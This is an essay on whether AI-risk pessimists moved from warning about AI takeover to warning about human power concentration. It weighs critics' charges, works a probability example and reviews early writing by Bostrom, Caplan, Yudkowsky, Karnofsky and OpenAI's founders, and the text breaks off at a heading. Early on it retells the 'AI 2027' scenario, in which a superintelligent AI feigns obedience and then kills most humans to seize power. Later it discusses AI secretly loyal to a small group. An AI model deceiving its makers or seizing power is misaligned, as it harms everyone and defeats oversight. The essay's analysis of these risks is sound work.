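# Did AI-risk pessimists move the goalposts to power concentration?

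## The charge and the risks it concerns

AI-risk pessimists are people who say publicly that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing catastrophe. Their best-known warning is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. If such a system became much more capable than people, it might take control of the world from them, and perhaps kill them. Since about 2023, writers on AI risk have talked more about a different danger, that a small group of humans might seize lasting power with AI that does exactly what they tell it. A sceptic might see this shift as a retreat from the earlier warning.

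The strongest version of the charge is that pessimists spent years predicting that capable AI systems would form goals of their own and turn on their makers. Companies then built capable systems, millions of people used them every day, and for the most part the systems did what their users asked. On this account, anyone who had made the prediction in good faith should have become less worried, but the pessimists stayed as worried as before and changed their reason. They now say AI is dangerous because it obeys, and so will serve a would-be dictator as readily as anyone else. If AI means catastrophe whether or not it obeys, no observation could reassure them. That would be moving the goalposts, which means replacing a failing claim with another to keep the same conclusion, without admitting the failure.

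The charge is persuasive largely because of this reversal over obedience. Evidence that AI systems follow instructions counts against a machine revolt, but obedient systems would, if anything, be more useful to a tyrant. The two worries are compatible. A bank's owners can worry both that the vault won't lock and that the manager who holds the key is dishonest, and repairing the lock fixes only the first problem. The reversal is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove the charge, and a fair test has to look at who said what, when, and why.

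### Three dangers

The older danger is AI takeover. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes it as AI systems seizing power and leaving humans disempowered, whether or not people survive. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes an example from "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI (one far beyond human ability) pretends to be obedient while it waits for its makers to believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, finding the remaining humans in its way, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons and ends up with all the power.

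Power concentration means a small group of humans gaining extreme and lasting power through AI that obeys them. Suppose a president whose term is ending decides to stay in office. Until now, the president would have needed soldiers to hold the streets, police to arrest the judges and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of these people might refuse. If AI systems fly the drones, read the mail and do the paperwork, the president would need only a handful of allies. This route is an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of state power that relies on AI in place of human cooperation. A company's owners might gain similar power through business.

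In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini describes the mechanism in one line of a list of worries that also includes phishing and addictive content: people in power will get "AI employees" that cost much less than human ones and "never push back against unethical requests". On this argument, people's reluctance to carry out such requests is a safeguard that nobody designed and that automation would remove. Losing it would close off one of the usual ways dictatorships end, so the result might be lock-in, an arrangement of power that is practically impossible to reverse.

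In gradual disempowerment, people lose power without anyone seizing it or ordering that outcome, even though every AI system obeys its operator. Firms replace their staff with AI because competitors have done so. Governments come to draw their revenue from automated companies instead of from wages, so they have less reason to give voters what they want. AI systems write most of what people read and watch. After some decades, people still hold elections, but their votes change very little. It is hard to say who has power by then, but it may be the companies and states themselves, along with the AI that runs them.

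*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* highlights one reason this might happen. To last, cultures have so far had to keep their people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once AI makes human labour obsolete, a culture can neglect its people and still survive. How stable such a state would be is open to dispute. A commenter on the forum page for *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that set out the idea, expected the same pressures to put power in the hands of some humans, or of plainly misaligned AIs, before humanity as a whole lost its influence. On that view, gradual disempowerment would lead to one of the other two dangers.

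These distinctions affect how far we should say a writer has moved. A writer who once feared a sudden AI takeover and now fears gradual disempowerment still thinks that humans in general will lose control. One who now fears a human dictator has moved further, because the threat is now a person seizing power instead of an AI.

### Who makes which part of the charge

The charge stated above combines claims from several critics. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, supplied the largest part in a March 2026 letter in his newsletter The Batch. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) wrote that an "anti-AI coalition" keeps manoeuvring to find arguments for slowing AI down. He cited a large study by a British group that had tested alarming messages on the public. By his account, the study found that the extinction message had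 "largely failed", while AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage resonated better, and job loss and harm to children moved people to act. He said "doomsayers" had pushed the extinction message a couple of years earlier and "our community beat it back". He told readers to expect a flood of messages on the newer themes.

Ng called AI-enabled warfare alarming and job losses tragic, and he said he respected anyone who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI, and to the lobbyists, politicians and companies that spread the results. He compared the likely damage to that of the campaign against nuclear power, which he said left the world with more air pollution and millions of early deaths. When the coalition makes an argument, he asks himself whether its position is consistent,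 or whether its members are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public".

That is a reasonable question to ask one person or organisation, but it works less well for a coalition. The coalition Ng describes includes companies seeking regulation that would hamper their rivals and individuals seeking attention, and such a mixed group will produce inconsistent messages even if no member changes position. Ng also does not list power concentration among the replacement arguments. When he says that the extinction message failed, he means that it failed to persuade people, which does not show that it was false. The charge of moving the goalposts requires that the prediction itself had started to look wrong.

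That premise comes from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*). But his post fits poorly with the rest of the charge, because he apparently took centralised control to be part of the old prediction. He counted it as good news that competition had so far prevented an outcome that "vests all power and control in a single entity", and said the doomers had not expected this. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They found "no standard argument to respond to" and accused the most prominent pessimists of stretching one theory to fit any evidence, which is a different fault from replacing it with another. Neither Sacks nor Barnett and colleagues call power concentration the new goalpost.

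Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, comes closer. She writes the newsletter AI Panic, which Ng thanked for pointing him to the British study. In the opening lines of one issue, as listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, she describes "an important shift in AI doomers' messaging" after years of extinction narratives that failed to resonate with the public. Like Ng, she is describing a message that did not catch on. Her other recent work criticizes the extinction claims themselves. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, faulted a documentary released that March for letting one pessimist after another predict the end of humanity unchallenged, which suggests that those pessimists had not retreated from extinction claims.

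The most prominent quarrel of autumn 2026 was also about the original prediction. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined and explained why he thought the dangers of AI were real but "doomerism" might be counterproductive. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that Pinker's public writing about AI had been dishonourable. Pinker answered in November with the long essay that opens with the "AI 2027" massacre. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, describes the dispute as being about whether thinking machines will kill us, and has Alexander putting the odds at 25 to 30 per cent.

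Accusations of bad faith were common that autumn, but the popular ones were aimed at AI companies. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) lists the motives that cynics ascribed to companies that issue warnings: advertising their products' power, distracting the public from present harms, or getting governments to shut out smaller competitors. He rejects all three, partly because the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

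Critics on the left have long argued roughly the reverse of the charge, that concentrated power is the real problem and talk of takeover hides it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes this view to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a similar case about data centres, AI weapons and the enrichment of executives. Pessimists who bring up power concentration may therefore be accused of making a new excuse, even as these critics say it was the real problem all along.

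### Four claims

The charge combines four claims: that the emphasis changed, that the same people changed it, that they did so because takeover had come to look less likely, and that they did not admit it. Each claim could be true or false without the others.

There is some evidence that the emphasis changed. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a writer sympathetic to the safety movement, says that its members increasingly worry about social problems they used to ignore or play down. But people can talk more about one danger without talking less about another. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described campaign groups coaching video-makers in Berkeley on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. By September, Fortune (2026) was reporting that extinction warnings had entered mainstream politics, citing Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz. Merchant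 (2026), a critic of the extinction narrative, titled his piece *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*. Ng's announcement that his side had beaten back that narrative looked premature within six months. The charge succeeds only if power concentration replaced AI takeover in somebody's case for alarm, rather than being added to it.

Whether the same people made the change is harder to establish, because "AI safety" has never had a fixed membership. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* restates the institute's argument from April 2023 that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology firms. The institute had not first predicted a machine revolt and then changed its mind. It also means something milder than the definition above, namely corporate dominance rather than permanent rule by a few. The people most worried about extinction have at times tried to distance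 themselves from such groups. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile essay by Landau-Taylor (2025) in Palladium Magazine, they gave up the name "AI safety" when people with smaller concerns adopted it, then gave up "AI alignment" for the same reason, and ended with "AI Notkilleveryoneism". On this account, they changed the name to preserve their original claim. Only the record of named individuals can show whether anyone replaced one danger with the other.

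The dates complicate the claim about reasons. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, noticed the case for worry changing three years before ChatGPT, so well-behaved chatbots cannot explain that shift. He read the early argument, above all in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as combining misalignment with a sudden jump in AI capabilities to conclude that an existential catastrophe was likely. By 2019 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the sudden jump, arguing that misaligned AI could displace human values slowly. Other writers had moved from misalignment to misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes values. Adamczewski observed that the newer arguments tended to be less detailed, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated people. This does not entirely clear the pessimists, since doubts about the sudden jump were doubts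 about the original takeover story. Campaigners may also have changed the subject because extinction polled badly, as Ng suspects. That might deserve criticism as opportunism, but they could have believed in takeover throughout.

The last claim is that the pessimists kept quiet about the change. Weiss-Blatt gives a small example of such silence in a December 2025 article on the protest group Stop AI. The group's website once said that any model trained with more than 10^23 computing operations risked runaway self-improvement and doom. At some point the group dropped the prediction, and it later proposed a ban that started at a hundred times that figure. Dozens of models have since passed the higher number too. Stop AI changed the threshold but not the danger it warned about, so this is not evidence of a move to power concentration, but it is the kind of conduct the charge alleges. A pessimist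 who wrote openly that AI takeover now seemed less likely, and that human power grabs had become the greater worry, would fit the other three claims but would not have moved the goalposts.

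## How to tell a moved goalpost from a changed mind

Someone who used to warn mostly about AI takeover and now warns mostly about power concentration may have moved the goalposts, but they may instead have changed their mind for good reasons, or added a second worry while fearing takeover as much as ever. If the shift is in a whole field, it may have come from new people who always cared more about human power grabs, without anyone changing their mind. Any of these would produce the same headlines, so counting articles won't distinguish them. Better evidence is how likely people think catastrophe is overall, when the change came, and whether anyone admitted a mistake.

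A person who is relabelling starts from the conclusion. When the old reason for worry weakens, they give more weight to the new one, so their total (the probability they give to catastrophe by any route) stays the same. This shift should come soon after evidence against the old worry, without any particular discovery about the new one. We should also expect the person to avoid saying that takeover looks less likely than it did, since readers would then ask why the total hadn't fallen.

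Both honest updating and relabelling can follow bad news for the takeover prediction, so timing alone cannot distinguish them. The difference is that an honest updater's total risk estimate falls, and they will usually say so. Some won't, because people are often slow to announce errors they have privately accepted, so silence is only fairly weak evidence of relabelling.

If someone has added a worry, their estimate of the risk of AI takeover stays the same and their estimate of the total risk goes up. The change should follow something that taught them about the second danger, such as a new paper or a political crisis, and they have no failed prediction to admit. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, looks like an example. It places power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but its summary says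 "Our top rated problem is power-seeking AI takeover". It counts only a few dozen people working on power concentration. A reader who accepted all of this might write only about power concentration while still thinking takeover the bigger danger, because one more article makes more difference on the less crowded subject.

When newcomers cause the shift, the older members' estimates and arguments stay the same, and the shift coincides with the newcomers' arrival. Nobody has an error to admit, so a critic waiting for the field to admit one will not get an admission.

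### An invented example

Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 30% probability, and gives power concentration a 10% probability if takeover does not happen. Their overall probability of power concentration is 7%, which is a tenth of the 70% chance that takeover does not happen. The two risks total 37%, and power concentration makes up 19% of that total.

New evidence then persuades them that takeover is only 10% likely. The table gives their position before the evidence and two positions they might hold afterwards.

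| | Takeover | Concentration if no takeover | Concentration overall | Total | Concentration's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 30% | 10% | 7% | 37% | 19% |
| Afterwards, updating honestly | 10% | 10% | 9% | 19% | 47% |
| Afterwards, protecting the total | 10% | 30% | 27% | 37% | 73% |

Suppose an honest forecaster lowers their probability of AI takeover from 30% to 10% and learns nothing new about human power grabs. Their probability of power concentration still rises from 7% to 9%, because humans now keep control in 90% of cases instead of 70%, and a tenth of those cases still end in power concentration. Of the 20 percentage points removed from takeover, 2 go to power concentration and 18 go to futures with neither disaster, so the total risk falls from 37% to 19%. Someone who wants to keep the total at 37% has to raise power concentration to 27%, which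 means raising its probability given human control from 10% to 30%.

Power concentration's share of the total rises in both cases, so a rising share doesn't show which one happened. This person became about half as worried overall, but a critic who noticed only that power concentration had gone from a fifth of their worry to nearly half might accuse them of changing the subject.

The total is more informative, though it doesn't settle the matter by itself. Suppose a government put its police drones under the command of a single official that same year. The person might then have good reason to raise the conditional figure, and an unchanged total would be a coincidence. So we also have to ask why the conditional figure went up, and whether the reason is about power concentration.

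The 10% is an average over different ways of avoiding takeover, and evidence that AI obeys people may change that average, which slightly favours the pessimists. Suppose that in 50 of the original 70 points AI never becomes powerful enough to take over, and power concentration follows in 4% of those cases. In the other 20 points AI becomes very powerful but obeys people, and power concentration follows in 25% of cases. Together these give 2 plus 5 points, the original 7. If the new evidence is that powerful systems obey, the 20 points taken from takeover are all added to the powerful and obedient group, making it 40. Power concentration then rises to 12 points, its probability given no takeover rises to about 13%, and the combined risk of takeover and power concentration is 22%.

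An honest person could therefore raise the conditional figure a little without new evidence about would-be dictators. But this effect alone would bring the total back to 37% only if every future saved from AI takeover ended in power concentration, which is a very strong assumption.

A group's average can also change because new people join, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose ten people hold the original figures, and ten newcomers join who each give takeover 5% and power concentration 20% if takeover does not happen, or 19% overall. The group's average for takeover drops from 30% to 17.5%, its average total drops from 37% to 30.5%, and power concentration's share of that total rises from 19% to 43%. An outsider might wrongly conclude that members had lowered their estimates of takeover. Following the same individuals over time avoids this mistake.

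Many people publish a p(doom), a single probability of catastrophe from AI, but they don't all mean the same catastrophe. If someone's 30% once covered only takeover and now includes power concentration, their estimate for takeover must have fallen even though the total hasn't changed, unless they give power concentration no chance at all.

### Revisions that can fail

Few people publish figures detailed enough for this kind of arithmetic, so we often have to judge the arguments instead. Philosophers of science have long faced a similar problem in deciding whether a scientist who amends a theory after a failed prediction has improved it or made an excuse for it.

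Karl Popper held that an honest thinker says in advance what would make them give up their position. Sceptics often put a similar challenge to AI-risk pessimists. In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that this test was too strict, because good scientists regularly fail it. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory until Einstein's replaced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong. So a pessimist who cannot say on the spot what would change their mind may still be arguing in good faith.

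Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories instead of one theory at a time. Researchers in what he called a research programme share a hard core of central claims that they are reluctant to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of extra assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that nobody expected, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. A series that fails either condition is degenerating.

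When a planet strays from its expected path, for example, a follower of Newton may suggest that an unseen planet is pulling on it. This protects Newton's theory, but it also predicts the new planet's position and mass, so other astronomers can look for it. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. Neither happened. Marxists explained both failures, the first with a theory of imperialism, but Lakatos thought they had devised these explanations only to protect the theory, and that Marxism had never successfully predicted a surprising new fact.

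For AI risk, the suspicious change is from "AI will seize control" to "AI will seize control, or people will use it to seize control". The second claim rules out fewer futures, so it is less informative and at least as probable as the first, whatever the evidence. A pessimist who makes this change deserves credit only if the part about people comes with its own predictions.

Warnings about power concentration do not always include such predictions. A post on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, supposes that "we're lucky and the alignment problem gets solved" and argues that AI could then produce states more stable and totalitarian than any before. The warning may well be sensible, but no observation in the next few years could contradict the claim that something *could* happen. Barnett and colleagues make a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,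 two of the most pessimistic writers on takeover. They say that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligent AI, but no testable ones about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". The same standard should apply to power concentration, because we want to know whether the worry is right before a dictator takes power.

The worry can meet this standard because it depends on mechanisms that should show up early, such as a single developer automating AI research and pulling far ahead of its rivals. 80,000 Hours itself lists developments that would be evidence against the worry. AI research might not speed up dramatically, or the speed-up might fade and let slower companies catch up. More companies might reach the frontier, or strong competition might keep putting the best models in ordinary people's hands. If AI systems did most of the research at the leading companies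 and rivals still caught up within months, that would be strong evidence against this route to power concentration.

Another mechanism is that leaders would no longer need many people's cooperation. According to the profile, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If organisations that rely heavily on AI still need large numbers of staff who can refuse an order, an important safeguard will have survived. The economic version of the worry can also be checked. By the profile's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. If those limits still held after AI had taken over much of human work, extreme concentration through wealth would look less likely. Pessimists would need to predict more than AI companies becoming rich, because nearly everyone expects that, and Lakatos gave a theory no credit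 for predictions that its rivals also make.

The most useful thing to watch may be how the AI systems behave. The routes to a coup that 80,000 Hours describes include military AI trained to be loyal to an official instead of to the law, and AI secretly loyal to a person or small group. Governments could test for both. It would be reassuring if military systems reliably refused unlawful orders, even from a head of government or the company that built them, and if outside auditors reliably found loyalties that a test team had planted.

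This also weakens the complaint that no observation could reassure someone who fears both disobedient and obedient AI. A system that does ordinary work as asked, seeks no power of its own and refuses to help with a coup would ease both fears. Some pessimists would not welcome it, because an AI that can refuse its operators may also be harder to correct if it has the wrong goals. A safeguard against dictators might therefore make AI takeover somewhat more likely.

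Lakatos's test has limits in a live dispute. He noted that we can check at once whether a revised theory predicts anything new, but may have to wait indefinitely to learn whether the predictions come true. He also wanted critics to be lenient with young research programmes, which may need decades to produce results, and he accepted that a degenerating one can recover. He thought it was not dishonest to stick with a struggling theory, so long as its supporters kept the record of its failures public. By that standard, pessimists may keep their estimate of the chance of AI takeover at 30% after some disappointing years, or start to worry about dictators on thin evidence, but they may not pretend they never made the earlier predictions.

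### Motives and truth

Critics of AI-risk talk often start with the motives behind it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and answered the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the public with talk of potential future risks.

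Even if he is right about every company, we would know only why they talk about these risks, not how large the risks are. The cigarette executives had the same motive to delay whether or not smoking was dangerous. People learned that it was dangerous from studies of smokers, which evidence about the executives could not have replaced.

The mistake here is to dismiss a claim because it serves the speaker's interests, which philosophers call a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies find that pollution from their factories is within the law. Those studies may be sound even though the findings suit the industrialists.

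An author's motives matter when we have to take their word for something. Readers can check the steps of a fully laid out argument themselves, but a bare estimate, such as a 30% chance of power concentration, depends much more on the author's judgement. We should give that estimate less weight if the author had a reason to want a high number, but we shouldn't conclude that the risk is low. If we discovered that the invented person had raised their figure from 10% to 30% only to keep the total from falling, we should ignore the increase and go back to whatever the other evidence supports. That might be 10%, or it might happen to be 30% even though the person moved the goalposts.

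Moving the goalposts is a charge about conduct, so evidence of motive is relevant. If a campaign group wrote in an internal memo that the takeover story was collapsing and that staff should switch to warning about dictators to keep the public frightened, that would be strong evidence for the charge against that group. But to learn whether a president with AI-run police and ministries could stay in office illegally, we would have to study those institutions.

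## What AI-risk writers said about human power grabs before 2023

AI-risk writers discussed the danger of human power grabs long before the chatbots that supposedly forced pessimists to adopt the idea. It appears in the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk" and in private emails between OpenAI's founders in 2017. Both were written while the pessimists' prediction still looked sound, which we would not expect if they had taken up the idea only to rescue that prediction. It is less clear how much the danger mattered to them. Some of the people closest to alignment research named it, explained why they thought misalignment was more urgent, and moved on.

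The oldest texts are the best test because a passage from 2002 or 2004 could not be part of the change that Adamczewski saw in the case for worry by 2019, while a passage from 2020 might already be part of it.

### Ruling the world with the first superintelligence

In his March 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom used his new term, "existential risk", for any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition might cover a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if it left most people alive. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not count, because humanity could eventually recover.

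He sorted the risks into four groups and put a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among the "shrieks", in which civilisation becomes far more advanced but achieves only a small part of what it could have. In his scenario, a small group controls the first superintelligence and can choose its goals. If the machine arrives suddenly and is powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". This is a case of power concentration that does not depend on misalignment, because the AI does what its owners want.

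The entry runs to about 110 words. Bostrom gave badly programmed superintelligence two entries of about the same length combined, one where it kills everybody and one where it takes over and pursues faulty goals. He also ranked the risks in each group roughly by probability. First among the shrieks was a case where a person whose mind has been copied onto a computer improves the copy until nobody can compete with it, and the copy then stops anyone else from doing the same. Flawed superintelligence came second and the totalitarian regime third. If we count the copy as a person, human power grabs took two of the three places. Bostrom thought the shrieks had "substantial probability".

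The rest of the paper also did not focus mainly on disobedient machines. His list of ways humanity could suddenly go extinct put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

Bostrom's worry differs from the recent one in an important way. His small group wins because its AI suddenly outclasses everything else in the world. The president in the earlier coup example needs only enough machines to replace soldiers and officials, and could get them even if AI improves gradually and several countries have it. Anyone who stopped believing in sudden jumps therefore had a reason to worry less about both Bostrom's dictators and AI takeover. The paper shows that people feared the same outcome long ago, but for somewhat different reasons.

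### A chapter on lasting tyranny

Bostrom returned to the subject as an editor when he and Milan Ćirković asked the economist Bryan Caplan to write about it (Caplan, Econlib, 2005). Caplan's chapter, "The totalitarian threat", appeared in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Caplan asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. He thought luck played a large part. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they starved millions of people. Caplan thought the Soviet and Chinese systems softened later because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

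A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting off contact with the outside world. It will then stop learning from other countries and fall behind them, perhaps so far that they can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan most feared a world government, which would have no other countries to envy or fall behind. He also feared any technology that solved the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret doubters in the ruling party, genetic tests that screen out independent thinkers, or medicine that keeps the dictator alive. He expected better surveillance to add little to these regimes' stability, because they were already stable as long as their leaders stayed committed.

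He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. He lowered that to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease in that time, and raised it to 25% if the number fell to one. Readers can use these estimates to see what to watch for and how far each development should change the probability, which they can't do with many later warnings.

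The chapter is good evidence that people who studied catastrophic risks took permanent dictatorship seriously, but Caplan was no AI-risk pessimist. After finishing the book, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that only nuclear war gave him pause among a long list of horrors that included AI. In the chapter, he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the excuse for a world government.

Caplan mentions AI only in a footnote about an exchange with Bostrom, who had suggested that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might let one nation or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan, the sceptic, found it "highly implausible" that the leader could keep its monopoly for long enough, given modern communications. So it was Bostrom, the pessimist, who thought AI might let a human government take over the world. They disagreed about how quickly rivals would catch up, which is still one of the main things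 to watch.

### Setting the villain aside

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence should do if its makers could get it to do anything. He proposed that it work out what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Two of his reasons concerned human power. He wanted to stop the programmers from hijacking humanity's future, since they were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI before anyone switched it on.

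To explain how rivals might avoid such a fight, Yudkowsky invented a character called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky would ask everyone else what general rule the programmers should follow, and delete each adviser's own name from the advice. Nobody would then recommend a rule that favoured Dennis. He thought even al-Qaeda programmers might agree to this, if they were clever enough to solve the technical problems and worried enough about their own mistakes. They could ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same machine. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they would have to look for advice that both sides could accept.

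This might work on people who want to be fair, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to take over the world and writes the code himself. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he asked readers to leave out the projects of "Dennises who just want to take over the world" and consider whether the others had anything to fight about.

He left such people out because he thought they would fail. If ordinary al-Qaeda programmers built a superintelligence, he wrote, it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as an AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces. Until somebody solved the technical problem, the builders' intentions would make no difference. Well-meaning researchers with venture capital would cause the same disaster and were far more likely to build a superintelligence first, so he would worry about them first. He regarded arguments about who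 should control AI as a distraction that people enjoy because they evolved in small tribes.

Yudkowsky therefore acknowledged the danger from humans but set it aside, because he thought alignment was too hard for a villain to get what he wanted. That reason holds only while alignment remains unsolved. If AI systems turn out to obey their makers, someone who accepted his argument in 2004 should become more afraid of Dennis. His essay implied this reversal, which critics find suspicious, 18 years before ChatGPT was released.

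He did take the temptations of well-meaning builders seriously. He observed that most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc because the winners fail at being nice. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he insisted that the "good guys" do not build an AI that values whatever its programmers favour, such as libertarianism or socialism. According to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Coherent extrapolated volition*, both he and Bostrom noted that the 2004 proposal limits the influence of a small group of programmers, which also weakens the incentive to build superintelligence first. But a rule that well-meaning builders adopt for themselves does not protect against someone planning a coup.

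In 2016, Holden Karnofsky was making AI risk a major priority at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed misuse first and then accidents, which included misaligned AI. He feared what "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions" might do with very powerful technology, and thought the damage could be "nearly limitless" and perhaps permanent. He doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes might make even a small chance very important.

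His funding plans, however, favored work on accidents. He could already name research problems in that area, such as how to stop an AI system from tampering with its reward signal, but he had only begun to hold conversations about which misuse dangers mattered most. He was particularly interested in ways to prevent misuse, but he was wary of paying people to discuss it because he thought they would have an incentive to attract attention to the subject, which might bring regulation too early. Ng suspects campaigners of seeking such regulation, but in 2016 the prospect of it made one of the field's main funders hesitate.

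Karnofsky also came close to forecasting the later shift. He thought that if researchers found very promising ways to reduce accidents, and those risks came to look much less serious, the result could be "a beneficial refocusing of attention on misuse risks". Since he described and approved of this change years before, critics can't assume that pessimists were evading criticism just because they changed the subject after good news about alignment. But his forecast is a defence only for those who accept that accidents now look much less serious. A pessimist who still thinks AI takeover is as likely as ever needs another explanation for the change.

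Open Philanthropy kept a similar division the following year. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of its AI programme, separated misalignment from "strategic risks", which come from how influential actors respond to advanced AI. That category could include a war or a race between companies as well as a coup.

### What OpenAI's founders told one another

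The legal fight between Elon Musk and OpenAI, which he co-founded, has also revealed private emails between its founders. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it might be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By 2016 Musk was worried about a dictatorship run through Google's AI laboratory, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

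In 2017 Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman had the same fear about him. The founders had decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. According to an account OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and absolute control. Sutskever and Brockman objected that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was the better-than-human AI they hoped to build.

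The email, excerpted in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, describes OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and for the same reason they did not want a company structure that would let Musk create one.

They also rejected Musk's assurance that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was really on track to build AGI. This is close to the modern argument about refusal, because a threat to quit loses its force if the company has, or is about to have, a machine that can do the staff's work.

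The founders wrote these emails to one another, not to frighten the public, so they are hard to explain as a change of message. But the founders were also bargaining over who would run the company, and warning a rival about dictatorship could help them win control. Tom's Hardware reports that at about the same time, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive and told him they did not fully trust his judgement. OpenAI also had a reason to publicise the dispute, because it was defending itself against Musk in court. But even if everyone involved mainly wanted power, in 2017 they expected one another to take an argument about AI dictatorship seriously.

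OpenAI made a milder version of the worry official policy in its 2018 Charter, which promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The promise was one clause in a longer pledge about sharing AI's benefits. In April 2026 the company replaced the Charter with five principles and warned that superintelligence could leave power with a small group of companies, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*. The warning gave more prominence to a danger OpenAI had already recognized in 2018.

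The early record of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, concerns risks other than human power grabs. Alexander cites a 62-page debate about the risk of superintelligence between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

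All this counts strongly against the theory that Amodei invented the danger to promote Anthropic, which did not yet exist. But the early warnings Alexander describes were about AI destroying humanity, and about competition that would make this more likely, so they don't show that Amodei was worried about dictators.

### A mention is not a priority

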